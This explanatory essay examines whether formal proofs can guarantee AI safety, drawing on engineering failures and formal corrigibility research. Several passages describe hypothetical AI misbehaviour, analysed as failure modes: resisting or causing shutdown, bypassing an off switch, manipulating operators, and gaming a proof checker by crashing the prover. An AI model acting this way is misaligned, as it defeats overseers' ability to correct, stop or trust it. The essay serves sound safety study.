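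Both parts of W were false on Ariane 5. The variable exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later because it was running the same program on the same flight. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data, so the rocket swung its engines to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The second assumption, that the two units would fail independently, was the subtler mistake. If each unit fails at random on one flight in 1,000, both fail on about one flight in a million, but if they fail for a shared reason, the second unit adds no protection. Similarly, when ten papers rest on one theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory can undermine all ten.

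A formal proof would probably have helped here. To prove that the conversion was safe, someone would have had to state a limit on the rocket's sideways speed. This assumption was buried in a mass of documents, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification, so nobody had anything to compare the limit with. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code, put flight-path data into specifications, and bring in outside reviewers to examine the arguments instead of checking that a verification had taken place. It also thought that every critical device should come with a statement of the conditions under which it works.

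Tests might have caught the error without any proof. But the simulations of the whole flight replaced the real measuring units with a software imitation, partly because the project regarded the units as already qualified. The flaw was in the units that the simulations left out, which illustrates Smith's point about simulations.

### What the models of two security protocols left out

Nobody had formally proved the braking logic or the rocket's software correct, but researchers have proved properties of security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other and agree on secret keys. In two well-known cases, an attack worked even though the proofs contained no mistake.

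Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 for two parties, Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity. Anyone can use a party's public key to encrypt a message that only that party can read. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Bob reasons that only Alice could have read his number, so he must be talking to her. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in a logic designed for the purpose, and derived the beliefs the two parties should end up with.

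Gavin Lowe found an attack on the protocol in 1995. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it to him, posing as Alice. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this reply but passes it to Alice, who thinks Mallory wrote it. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Mallory, as the protocol requires. Mallory sends the number to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

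The requirement R was that Bob accepts someone as Alice only if Alice meant to talk to him, and the specification S was the three messages. The earlier analysis assumed that the parties to a conversation follow the rules, so under the environment assumptions W the attacker was an outsider. That may have been reasonable for a small network in 1978. Lowe fixed the protocol by having Bob put his name in the second message. Alice would then see that the reply came from Bob, not Mallory, and would stop.

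The other case concerns WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could decrypt traffic without violating either property.

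The phone starts using the key when it receives the handshake's third message. If the access point doesn't get an answer, it sends that message again. Many phones reinstalled the key when they received the repeated message, which reset a counter that was supposed to make every packet's encryption different. An attacker could block the answer, wait for the repeated message and collect packets that the phone had encrypted with the same stream of bits.

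Reusing the stream can expose the messages. The phone encrypts a message by comparing it with the stream bit by bit, writing 0 where the two match and 1 where they differ. With the stream 1010, the message 0110 becomes 1100, and the message 0011 becomes 1001. An attacker who compares the two encrypted messages in the same way gets 0101, the same result as comparing the two original messages, because the stream cancels out. If the attacker can guess one of the original messages, they can work out the other.

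The model in the 2005 proof covered the agreement on a key but not its installation, so it could not express the requirement that the phone install each key only once. Proofs about the encryption method assumed that the counter never repeats a value under the same key. A grader who checked each proof line by line would have passed them all, because each was valid on its own, even though the encryption proofs relied on an assumption that the 2005 proof did not establish.

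### The assumptions behind an AI's goal

A formal goal that refers to the world needs its own W, which would have to cover far more than a runway or a rocket's flight path. Suppose the requirement is that people can stop an AI before it does serious harm, and the specification is that the AI halts whenever its receiver gets a signal. A proof that the specification meets the requirement has to assume that somebody notices the danger in time, that the organisation allows them to act, that they want to act, that the signal reaches the receiver, that the chips work as documented, and that no other copy of the AI is running elsewhere. Most of these assumptions are expectations in van Lamsweerde's sense.

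The number of assumptions is a problem in itself. If a proof depends on 50 assumptions, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI can affect whether assumptions about its environment hold. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) explains that Jackson counts something as an environmental assumption only if it holds however the machine is built and whatever it does. For example, rain falls on a runway whatever the braking software does. But an AI that talks to the operator every day might persuade them that nothing is wrong, so "the operator will want to stop the AI if it is doing harm" doesn't meet this condition. Neither does "the company will let the operator act" if the AI earns most of the company's income. The AI is more like Mallory, the attacker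 in security protocols, than like the weather, because the assumption fails through the behaviour of a participant in the system.

One could try to move such statements from W into R by requiring the AI not to interfere with the operator's judgement. That is sensible, but somebody then has to define the difference between informing a person and manipulating them, which brings back the difficulty of writing the goal. Formal models of whether an AI would let people switch it off also have to make assumptions about the AI's beliefs and the person's rationality.

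W is also written in particular concepts, and these may no longer fit the AI's model of the world as it learns. Zave and Jackson call the link between a formal term and the world a designation, which is an informal description, so no checker can test it. Suppose a goal uses the term "operator" for whoever logs in to a certain account. At first the AI's model of the world contains one person who uses the account, and the term is clear. Later the AI learns that three people share the password and that a script logs in overnight. "The operator" could now mean the person hired for the job, any of the three, or whatever is logged in at the moment. All of these readings agree with every case the designers considered, but they give different results when the script sends a command. The proof can't settle which reading is right, because it uses the symbol without establishing what the symbol refers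 to.

When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc, who studied this problem in 2011, called it an ontological crisis. Kosoy and Appel's theory avoids part of the difficulty by defining goals in terms of computations, which don't depend on any one agent's model of physics, but someone still has to specify which computations are people.

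Ariane 5 is perhaps the most worrying precedent for grading research. Suppose an agent submits a training method with a proof that the resulting AI can be stopped, and W is true of the AI systems that exist at the time. A developer then uses the method on a successor that is much better at persuasion. The proof and the grade are unchanged, but the assumption about operators is no longer true. Each grade would need a statement of the conditions under which it applies, and someone would have to check those conditions again for every new system.

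### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most developed proposal for handling these assumptions puts them in a separate component that people can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose 17 authors include David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Omohundro, defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee of its safety. Three components produce the guarantee:

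- a world model, which describes how the AI system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which gives assurance that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is W, the safety specification is R (despite its name), and what the AI system does is S. The assurance could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

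The world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Where there is uncertainty, the model should if possible be cautious and allow for more outcomes than will really occur. Take a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is how strongly it can brake. On a dry road a might be 8 metres per second squared, and the car needs 25 metres. A cautious model would allow for any value from 3 to 8. The car then has to keep about 67 metres clear, and the guarantee holds on every road in that range without anyone having to measure the road. But on ice a might be 1, and the car would need 200 metres. If the model allowed for that too, the car could hardly drive in traffic.

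The same approach would have dealt with much of what went wrong at Warsaw and on Ariane 5. If the model had let an aircraft land on one wheel, or let the sideways variable take any value a rocket could physically produce, the proof would have failed and the engineers would have seen why. The approach works less well for people, because engineers can prove hardly any useful requirement from a model that lets an operator do anything.

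A quantitative guarantee also can't be better than the model behind it. Let ε be the upper limit on the probability of harm if the model is adequate, and let q be the probability that it isn't. The most that anyone can conclude is

P(harm) ≤ ε + q.

If ε is one in a million and q is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and a proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it. The framework allows a distribution over world models, which reduces q, but there is always some chance that the right model isn't among them.

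### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, a software engineer, made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He mainly criticized the framework and an earlier paper in which Max Tegmark and Omohundro had called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AI of human level or beyond. Like Smith, Dickson started from the fact that proofs are about symbols. He argued that in the physical world, the best one can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of an AI's behavior over a short period.

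Dickson thought the approximations would be worst where the danger is greatest. Engineers have good models of simple machines, but the threats that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and whole societies. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce something harmful would require predicting what any DNA sequence does inside a person. Even with a perfect set of scientific laws, one would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody could collect. He didn't expect AI to make the plan work either, because an AI able to build such models would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

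Omohundro answered that safety engineering doesn't depend on simulating everything. He argued that the physics of everyday objects is well understood, and that engineers can use cautious limits where they can't predict exactly and choose designs that are easy to reason about. Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, replied to this and other criticisms in 2025. She stressed that a guarantee is always relative to a world model, and that the approach suits AI systems with a well-defined job better than general-purpose assistants.

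The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different requirements in mind. For example, proving that the DNA machine never makes anything harmful requires a model of human biology, as Dickson says. Proving that it makes only sequences signed by a licensing body requires a model of the machine and some cryptography, which is the sort of design Omohundro favours. This narrower requirement is provable because the licensing body judges which sequences are harmful. Whether people are any safer then depends on an assumption about that body's judgement, which the proof doesn't include.

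So the replies make a good case for proofs about well-defined devices, but a much weaker one for a complete goal. If a goal covers everything an AI does, the difficult parts can't be left to someone else, and the goal's world model has to include the people, institutions and minds that Dickson thought no one could model.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk research, backed the approach with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. The framework has not yet produced a guarantee for a leading general-purpose model. Proofs about code are a more modest aim and need a much shorter W. Von Hippel's calculator app, for example, depends on little beyond the computer it runs on, so people could read all of its assumptions.

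## What must be trusted when a proof is accepted

Anyone who relies on a proof about the calculator app also relies on the proof checker, the compiler that translates the app into machine instructions, and the chip that runs them. If any of these has an error, the app can misbehave even though the proof passes. The trusted base includes everything that could be wrong without the proof check revealing it.

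The argument's fourth premise is that checking research against a formal goal takes less work and is more reliable than judging it directly. Machine-checked mathematics supports this, but the trusted base for a theorem about prime numbers is unusually small because the theorem doesn't have to control a machine.

### What the trusted base contains

For a verified program, the trusted base consists of:

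- the top specification, which states what the whole system must do;
- the environment assumptions;
- the proof checker and the programs that run it and report its result;
- the compiler, libraries, operating system and chips that the program needs;
- any part of the program that nobody has verified.

Submission B is the agent with a proof that it halts one step after receiving a stop signal. The proof starts when Received(t) becomes true, but other code has to read the receiver and set that value. If nobody has verified that code and it misses a signal, B keeps running even though its proof is still valid.

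People have to trust more things when an agent submits a training method with a proof that the resulting models meet a formal goal. These include the goal, the assumptions about the world, and the code and hardware that carry out the training. People also have to trust that the model in the theorem matches the one they use. A theorem might treat a model's arithmetic as exact, for example, but chips round their results. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if a chip adds from left to right and rounds each time, but to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first.

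Attackers can also target the tools. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who builds verified systems, retells a warning Ken Thompson gave in 1984. Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly added a back door to a certain program. The compiler would also copy the alteration into every new version of itself. The attacker could then delete the changes from the source code, and nobody who read the source of either program would find anything wrong. If AI agents write the tools that grade alignment research, reading the tools' source code may not be enough to rule out this kind of tampering.

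### Bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that came with machine-checked proofs. Each program runs on several computers that exchange messages to keep copies of the same data. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a tool that imitated unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

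| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had saved the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A request could take effect twice |
| The protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | – |

The specifications, tools and connecting code that contained the bugs typically ran to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about neighbouring components. Chapar's algorithm, for example, required a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. When an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. One of Verdi's bugs occurred in code generated from the verified program itself.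 The proof didn't cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

In IronFleet, the tool that ran the checks stopped reading after the message that gave the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that number could be zero, and the tool would then approve any program, even one that asserted something false, because it missed a later message reporting the crash. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its package included incompatible libraries. Running out of memory could have had the same effect.

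This bug is perhaps the most worrying of the 16 for grading research by proof. An agent trained to pass the check might discover that enormous submissions always pass because they exhaust the prover's memory, and it would then have no reason to learn to write valid proofs.

IronFleet's specification also didn't require that each request take effect only once. The program did prevent repeats, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A request to add 1 to a counter could then add 2. The developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it an error, because they understood the promised property differently.

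The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that proof works, since such protocols are known to be hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified systems and found 12 in protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Derek Jones's mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) adds that a fair comparison would ask which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, a question the Fonseca study doesn't answer.

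Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it. If one component in ten contains a mistake, and one mistake in a hundred coincides with a gap in the verification, only one component in a thousand would fail. But this estimate assumes the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, which is doubtful if an agent is searching for gaps.

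Simple tests can find many of the gaps first. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed mainly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests only gave the tools something that should fail.

### Random tests of C compilers

A study of compilers offers a more direct comparison because it tested verified and unverified software in similar ways. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct output, so if two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong.

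"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly. One version of a widely used compiler got the comparison "is 1 greater than 255?" wrong when the two numbers were stored in different formats. The earlier program that finds the largest number in a list relies on such comparisons, so this compiler bug could make it replace 255 with 1 even though its proof is correct.

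One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's behaviour. The proof did not cover the part that first processes a program, and the testers found six bugs there that produced wrong code. In one, CompCert miscalculated whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, a separate program, caught the oversized numbers.

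The middle part of a compiler rewrites programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in this part of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, which was verified. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find bugs that produce wrong code. This is strong evidence that proof prevents errors that ordinary development leaves behind. It isn't conclusive, because the random test programs didn't use some features of C, such as decimal numbers and text strings.

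CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by extending the proof to more of the first stage, which removed some code from the trusted base. Later versions still had other faults. A commenter on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* recalls that random tests found missing cases after CompCert gained support for larger integers. The compiler stopped with an error in those cases, which is much safer than producing a wrong program that looks right.

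Yang and colleagues also never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. That supports running a proof through several independently written checkers, as the Lean community did with the Riemann hypothesis. However, in an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programmers who worked separately often made related mistakes. Using more checkers lowers the chance that a bug like those Breitner described lets a false proof pass, but it doesn't protect against a wrong specification, because every checker receives the same one.

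Some people would accept a larger trusted base in order to check more kinds of claim. A reader of Chlipala's post *Rewrite All the Code All the Time* pointed out that formal checkers are almost never wrong but handle few kinds of claim, and that language models can judge many more kinds with more mistakes. A grader could use both, but the trusted base would then include the language model, and agents could learn which errors it misses, as they can with human reviewers.

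### One proof for a whole system

One might expect the trusted base to grow as engineers verify more of a system, since each new layer needs its own specification, which can be very long. The definition of a programming language may fill a book, even when the specification of a program written in it fits on a page.

Layers can also conflict. Suppose a program reads the 101st element of a 100-element list. C leaves the result undefined, so the compiler may handle it in any way. If the programmer's proof assumes that the program gets a harmless default value, the compiler might remove a safety check that the proof depended on. Yang and colleagues mention a real case in which programmers at Google accidentally introduced an undefined operation while reorganising code, and the compiler then turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

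Chlipala argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* (2026) that verifying more layers can reduce what people have to trust if engineers join the separate proofs into a single theorem about the whole system. He and his colleagues did this for an internet-controlled lightbulb, with a proof that covers all the digital parts. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes the project.

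At the top is the application, the program that controls the bulb. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, and a processor carries them out. The engineers described the processor in a hardware description language and put it on a reconfigurable chip. Four specifications connect the layers:

| Specification | What it connects | Trusted after the proofs are joined? |
|---|---|---|
| A: what the application must do | The user's wishes and the program | Yes |
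| L: what the programming language means | The program and the compiler | No |
| M: what machine instructions do | The compiler and the processor | No |
| H: what the hardware language means | The processor design and the physical chip | Yes |

If we leave out the designs themselves, the proofs have the form

H ⊢ M, M ⊢ L and L ⊢ A, so H ⊢ A.

The first proof takes H as given and shows that the processor carries out instructions as M requires. The second shows that compiled programs behave as L requires, and the third shows that the application does what A requires. The final theorem, H ⊢ A, doesn't mention L or M, so an auditor doesn't have to read them.

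Suppose M omits what the processor does when it multiplies. The proof about the processor still succeeds, because there is less to prove. But the proof about the compiler fails if compiled programs need to multiply. If they never do, the omission can't affect the bulb. Now suppose M includes behavior that the processor doesn't have. Then the proof about the processor fails. Any error left in M is therefore harmless to the final theorem, though it might matter for some property that the theorem doesn't cover.

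This works only if both neighbouring proofs use exactly the same specification. If engineers write L once for the compiler and again for the application, perhaps in different formal languages, the two versions may differ, in which case the proofs can't be combined. DeepSpec (2019), a research project that included Chlipala, calls specifications "two-sided" when both sides exercise them. Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, imagine large systems built from verified components connected this way.

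Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request could leave the counter at any value. Anyone who tried to prove that a request adds exactly 1 would have got stuck and noticed the missing condition. Extending the proofs to the code that sends and receives messages could also have prevented about half of the 11 bugs in the connecting code.

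Even with a single theorem, people still have to trust the checker, and the chip has to behave as assumed in H. The theorem also depends on assumptions about the outside world. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) describes a later project that verified software that opens a garage door only for the holder of a secret key. If a thief steals the key, the door opens and the theorem is still true. In response to Appel and colleagues, the blogger egdaylight objects that nobody can fully verify a system of hardware and software, even in principle, but agrees that verification is useful in practice.

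The top specification may also omit something important. Chlipala gives the example of a company email server whose specification requires it to show an employee the right messages, in any order. A server could meet this requirement and still leak information by choosing an order that depends on what is in the boss's inbox. Even if the specification fixes the order, the server's response time can reveal something. Chlipala suggests specifying a set of fixed behaviours that are all safe and letting the system choose one. For an AI, someone would first have to determine which behaviours are safe.

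Chlipala hopes these methods will help with AI systems that design their successors, and uses compilers as a test case. Suppose someone proves that a compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it translates, then uses it to translate itself. The new copy behaves like the original, so it preserves behaviour too, and so does every later copy. The argument works because everyone agrees on what a correct compiler does, but nobody has a comparable definition for a chain of increasingly capable AI researchers.

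### Human values as a legacy system

Chlipala also uses the lightbulb to argue that a formal goal for AI might be better if it didn't mention people. Programmers use "legacy system" to mean old software that still matters but nobody fully understands. Human values resemble one, because evolution never favoured values that a computer could easily interpret. Coherent extrapolated volition would put a description of people at the top of the specification, where a proof can't catch mistakes.

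The argument has four premises:

1. Complex specifications are more likely to contain errors.
2. Any adequate description of human values is complex.
3. A complex specification makes the system and its proof complex too.
4. A short specification could lead to what people want without describing them.

If a specification has N separate concerns and each can interact with every other, the number of cases in the proof grows roughly as N². There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten concerns and 4,950 for a hundred.

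This may matter less for the proof itself than Chlipala fears. After the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 4,950 cases might not be very difficult to prove. Engineers can also divide a system into modules so that most pairs never interact. Validation probably takes more work, since people have to decide what they want when concerns conflict. For example, an AI that should be honest and protect privacy may have to answer a question when the truth would reveal a secret. At one hour a pair, 4,950 decisions would take a full-time worker about two and a half years.

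*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* independently supports the view that a full description of human values is impractical. It reports lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment, which imply that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable. *The Specification Spectrum* describes a similar problem in ordinary software, saying that the formal specification for a messy application is often longer and harder to write than the program.

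A short specification is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily safe, because it may leave out something people care about. IronFleet's specification, for example, would have needed to be longer to prevent repeated requests.

The comparison with programming languages also has a weakness. The lightbulb's final theorem can leave out the definition of the language because the owner wants light and doesn't care how programmers produced it. But people do care what happens to humans, so the same reasoning doesn't justify leaving humans out of a theorem about an AI's goals. Chlipala suggests that an AI could build its own model of humans and prove that the model helps it achieve some simpler goal. Whether that is good for humans depends on the simpler goal, because an accurate model of people is also useful for manipulating them.

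### What a short specification might contain

Chlipala acknowledges that nobody may be clever enough to find a suitable short specification, but proposes a starting point in *An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment*. The AI would identify the individuals that matter by looking for well-integrated computation above a certain scale, always choosing the largest such unit in a given place.

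The reasoning is that only beings within a narrow range of computing power would work on alignment. Simpler ones couldn't understand the problem, and more powerful ones would already have built AI that improves itself. A rule that selects minds of roughly this scale should therefore pick out whoever needs alignment, without describing humans in particular. The minimum scale would exclude single cells. Choosing the largest unit would pick out a whole person instead of half a brain. Companies wouldn't count, because their members pursue different aims and don't act as one mind.

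Chlipala worries that the rule might get easy cases wrong by excluding children, whose brains are still developing, and including supercomputers. By the post's estimates, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and the Frontier supercomputer about 10^18. Any minimum that includes people therefore includes Frontier, unless Frontier fails the integration test, and Chlipala thinks computers integrate better than groups of people do. Lowering the minimum to include children would include more machines too.

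Even a perfect list of individuals wouldn't determine how an AI should treat them. Chlipala suggests that an AI might work out what minds of a given scale should be expected to want, or might avoid interfering with them. It could measure interference by how much its actions disturb the statistical patterns in those minds. An AI that cures a person's depression might score badly on that measure, while one that does nothing would score very well. The definition would need to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so it would again depend on human values.

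In *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, Chlipala argues that an AI's exact goal may matter less than people think. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would need intelligent systems to protect them, because paperclips can't defend themselves against unexpected threats. Signals can't travel faster than light, so those systems would have to be spread out and make their own decisions. Local conditions would make them different from one another. Many goals might therefore lead an AI to fill the universe with diverse, individual minds, which some writers regard as the ultimate purpose of AI.

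Readers objected that such a universe could still contain nothing people value. The minds might suffer constantly because suffering made them better guards, or they might have no experiences at all. Chlipala replied that evolution also produced humans without sharing their values, and asked for a rigorous definition of torment that would apply to minds unlike ours. The request is reasonable, but the proposal needs that definition too, because without it nobody can prove that a short specification rules torment out. Chlipala also accepts that the AI would need some special deference to human-like intelligence, which somebody would have to specify.

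Chlipala's method looks more promising for a single property. A specification for a stop button could require that the chips lose power within a second of someone pressing it. Such a specification can refer to the button and the chips without describing human values, and engineers could verify the digital parts between them as one system, as they did with the lightbulb. People would still decide when to press the button, and the theorem would not cover that decision.

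## Formal definitions of corrigibility and the faults found in them

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is a single property, and people agree fairly well on what it means. Researchers have tried to define it mathematically since about 2010, so we can use their results to test the argument's first three premises: that people can write a formal goal, that the goal matches what they want, and that its assumptions about the world hold.

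Researchers usually model an AI as an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected score. With almost any scoring function, the agent can score more while it is running, so it has a reason to keep people away from the off switch. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed what a scoring function would have to do about this:

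1. It makes the agent shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It lets the agent build other agents only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal task.

### Utility indifference

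Soares and colleagues used a model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One function, U_N, scores the normal task, and another, U_S, gives a high score for shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 from its task. It then gains by preventing a press if shutting down scores 3, and by causing one if shutting down scores 50, perhaps by doing something harmful so that the programmers want to shut it down.

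A natural solution is to make the two cases equally good for the agent. Stuart Armstrong had proposed this five years earlier. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people, and an AI that was indifferent to the explosion. In Soares and colleagues' version, the score is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

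f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Here a is the agent's first action and E is an expected value. If the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, then f(a) is 7, and the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it won't give up any of its expected task score to change the chance of a press.

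The same paper describes two faults. One arises when the agent has to write software for heavy machinery. If the machinery responds to the shutdown button, the agent expects a task score of 10. If it doesn't, the software is slightly easier to write and the agent expects 10.01, but U_S falls to −1,000 because the machinery keeps running after a shutdown. The correction f(a) rises from 7 to 1,010.01, which cancels the loss. The agent therefore expects 10.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it writes the software that doesn't respond to it.

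The other fault is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed when things go badly. If a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, it expects 5 from just watching. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 on tails too. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after every setback so that people would press it.

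Soares and colleagues' proof about the button is still correct, but the statement it proves is weaker than either condition 2 or condition 3, even though it sounds like them. The agent ranks actions by their expected task score when nobody presses the button, and building the arm raises that score.

Later repairs fixed some faults and left others. Armstrong's own version gave agents a reason to keep their machines stoppable, but made them take bad gambles, as if they held false beliefs. Carey and Everitt (2023) write in *Human Control* that another version, causal indifference, made agents prepare for every instruction but gave them no reason to keep people properly informed. They concluded that no algorithm had yet met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. Holtman (2019) had proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that a safety layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes".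 The proof therefore depends on an assumption about the environment, and Holtman acknowledges that forces in a hostile universe may be strong enough to break the layer.

All these formulas also need a definition of shutting down, which Soares and colleagues left open. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but making the site safe could keep part of the agent running for days.

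### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the AI uncertain about what the human wants, so that a press of the switch gives it useful information. The AI is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the switch, defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

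Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The human knows which value is correct and tries to allow the action only if it is good.

| The AI's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a human who errs 30% of the time | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × −20 = −6 | 5.7 |
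| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the human never errs, the AI gains 2 by deferring, because the human stops the bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never loses by deferring to such a human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e in both directions, deferring is worth 9 − 11e, compared with 7 for acting at once. The AI therefore stops deferring once e is above 2/11, or about 18%. At an error rate of 30%, for example, deferring is worth only 5.7, so the AI bypasses the switch.

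Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered human error, giving the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The AI's reason to defer also shrinks as it becomes more certain of what the human wants. Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask too often to be useful (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that these AIs sometimes override people.

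Whether an override is a good idea depends on whether the AI's beliefs are right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which appeared about ten months after the off-switch game, Carey (2017) considered what happens when they are wrong. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method Leike thought came closest to a formal theory of alignment. In Carey's examples, a programmer has made a sign error in the AI's description of the human's preferences.

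The same error would keep the AI in the game above from deferring. Suppose the programmer enters +20 instead of −20. The AI then thinks the action is worth either 10 or 20, so it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 from acting at once. If it allows for a 1% chance that the human presses the switch by accident, deferring is worth only 0.99 × 11 = 10.89. The AI therefore acts, and it would treat any press of the switch as an accident. It is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it doesn't consider that the action might be harmful.

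Carey's own game has a risky action worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative worth 1. One AI in ten has the sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. In 5% of all cases, a faulty AI takes this action when it is actually worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the human's average payoff. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average payoff is negative whatever orders the human gives.

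Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the AI can decide whether to obey it. Separate code that forces the AI to obey lets the human get an average of 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference. It worked if avoiding the command left the AI worse off, and failed if the AI gained even a trivial amount by avoiding it, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

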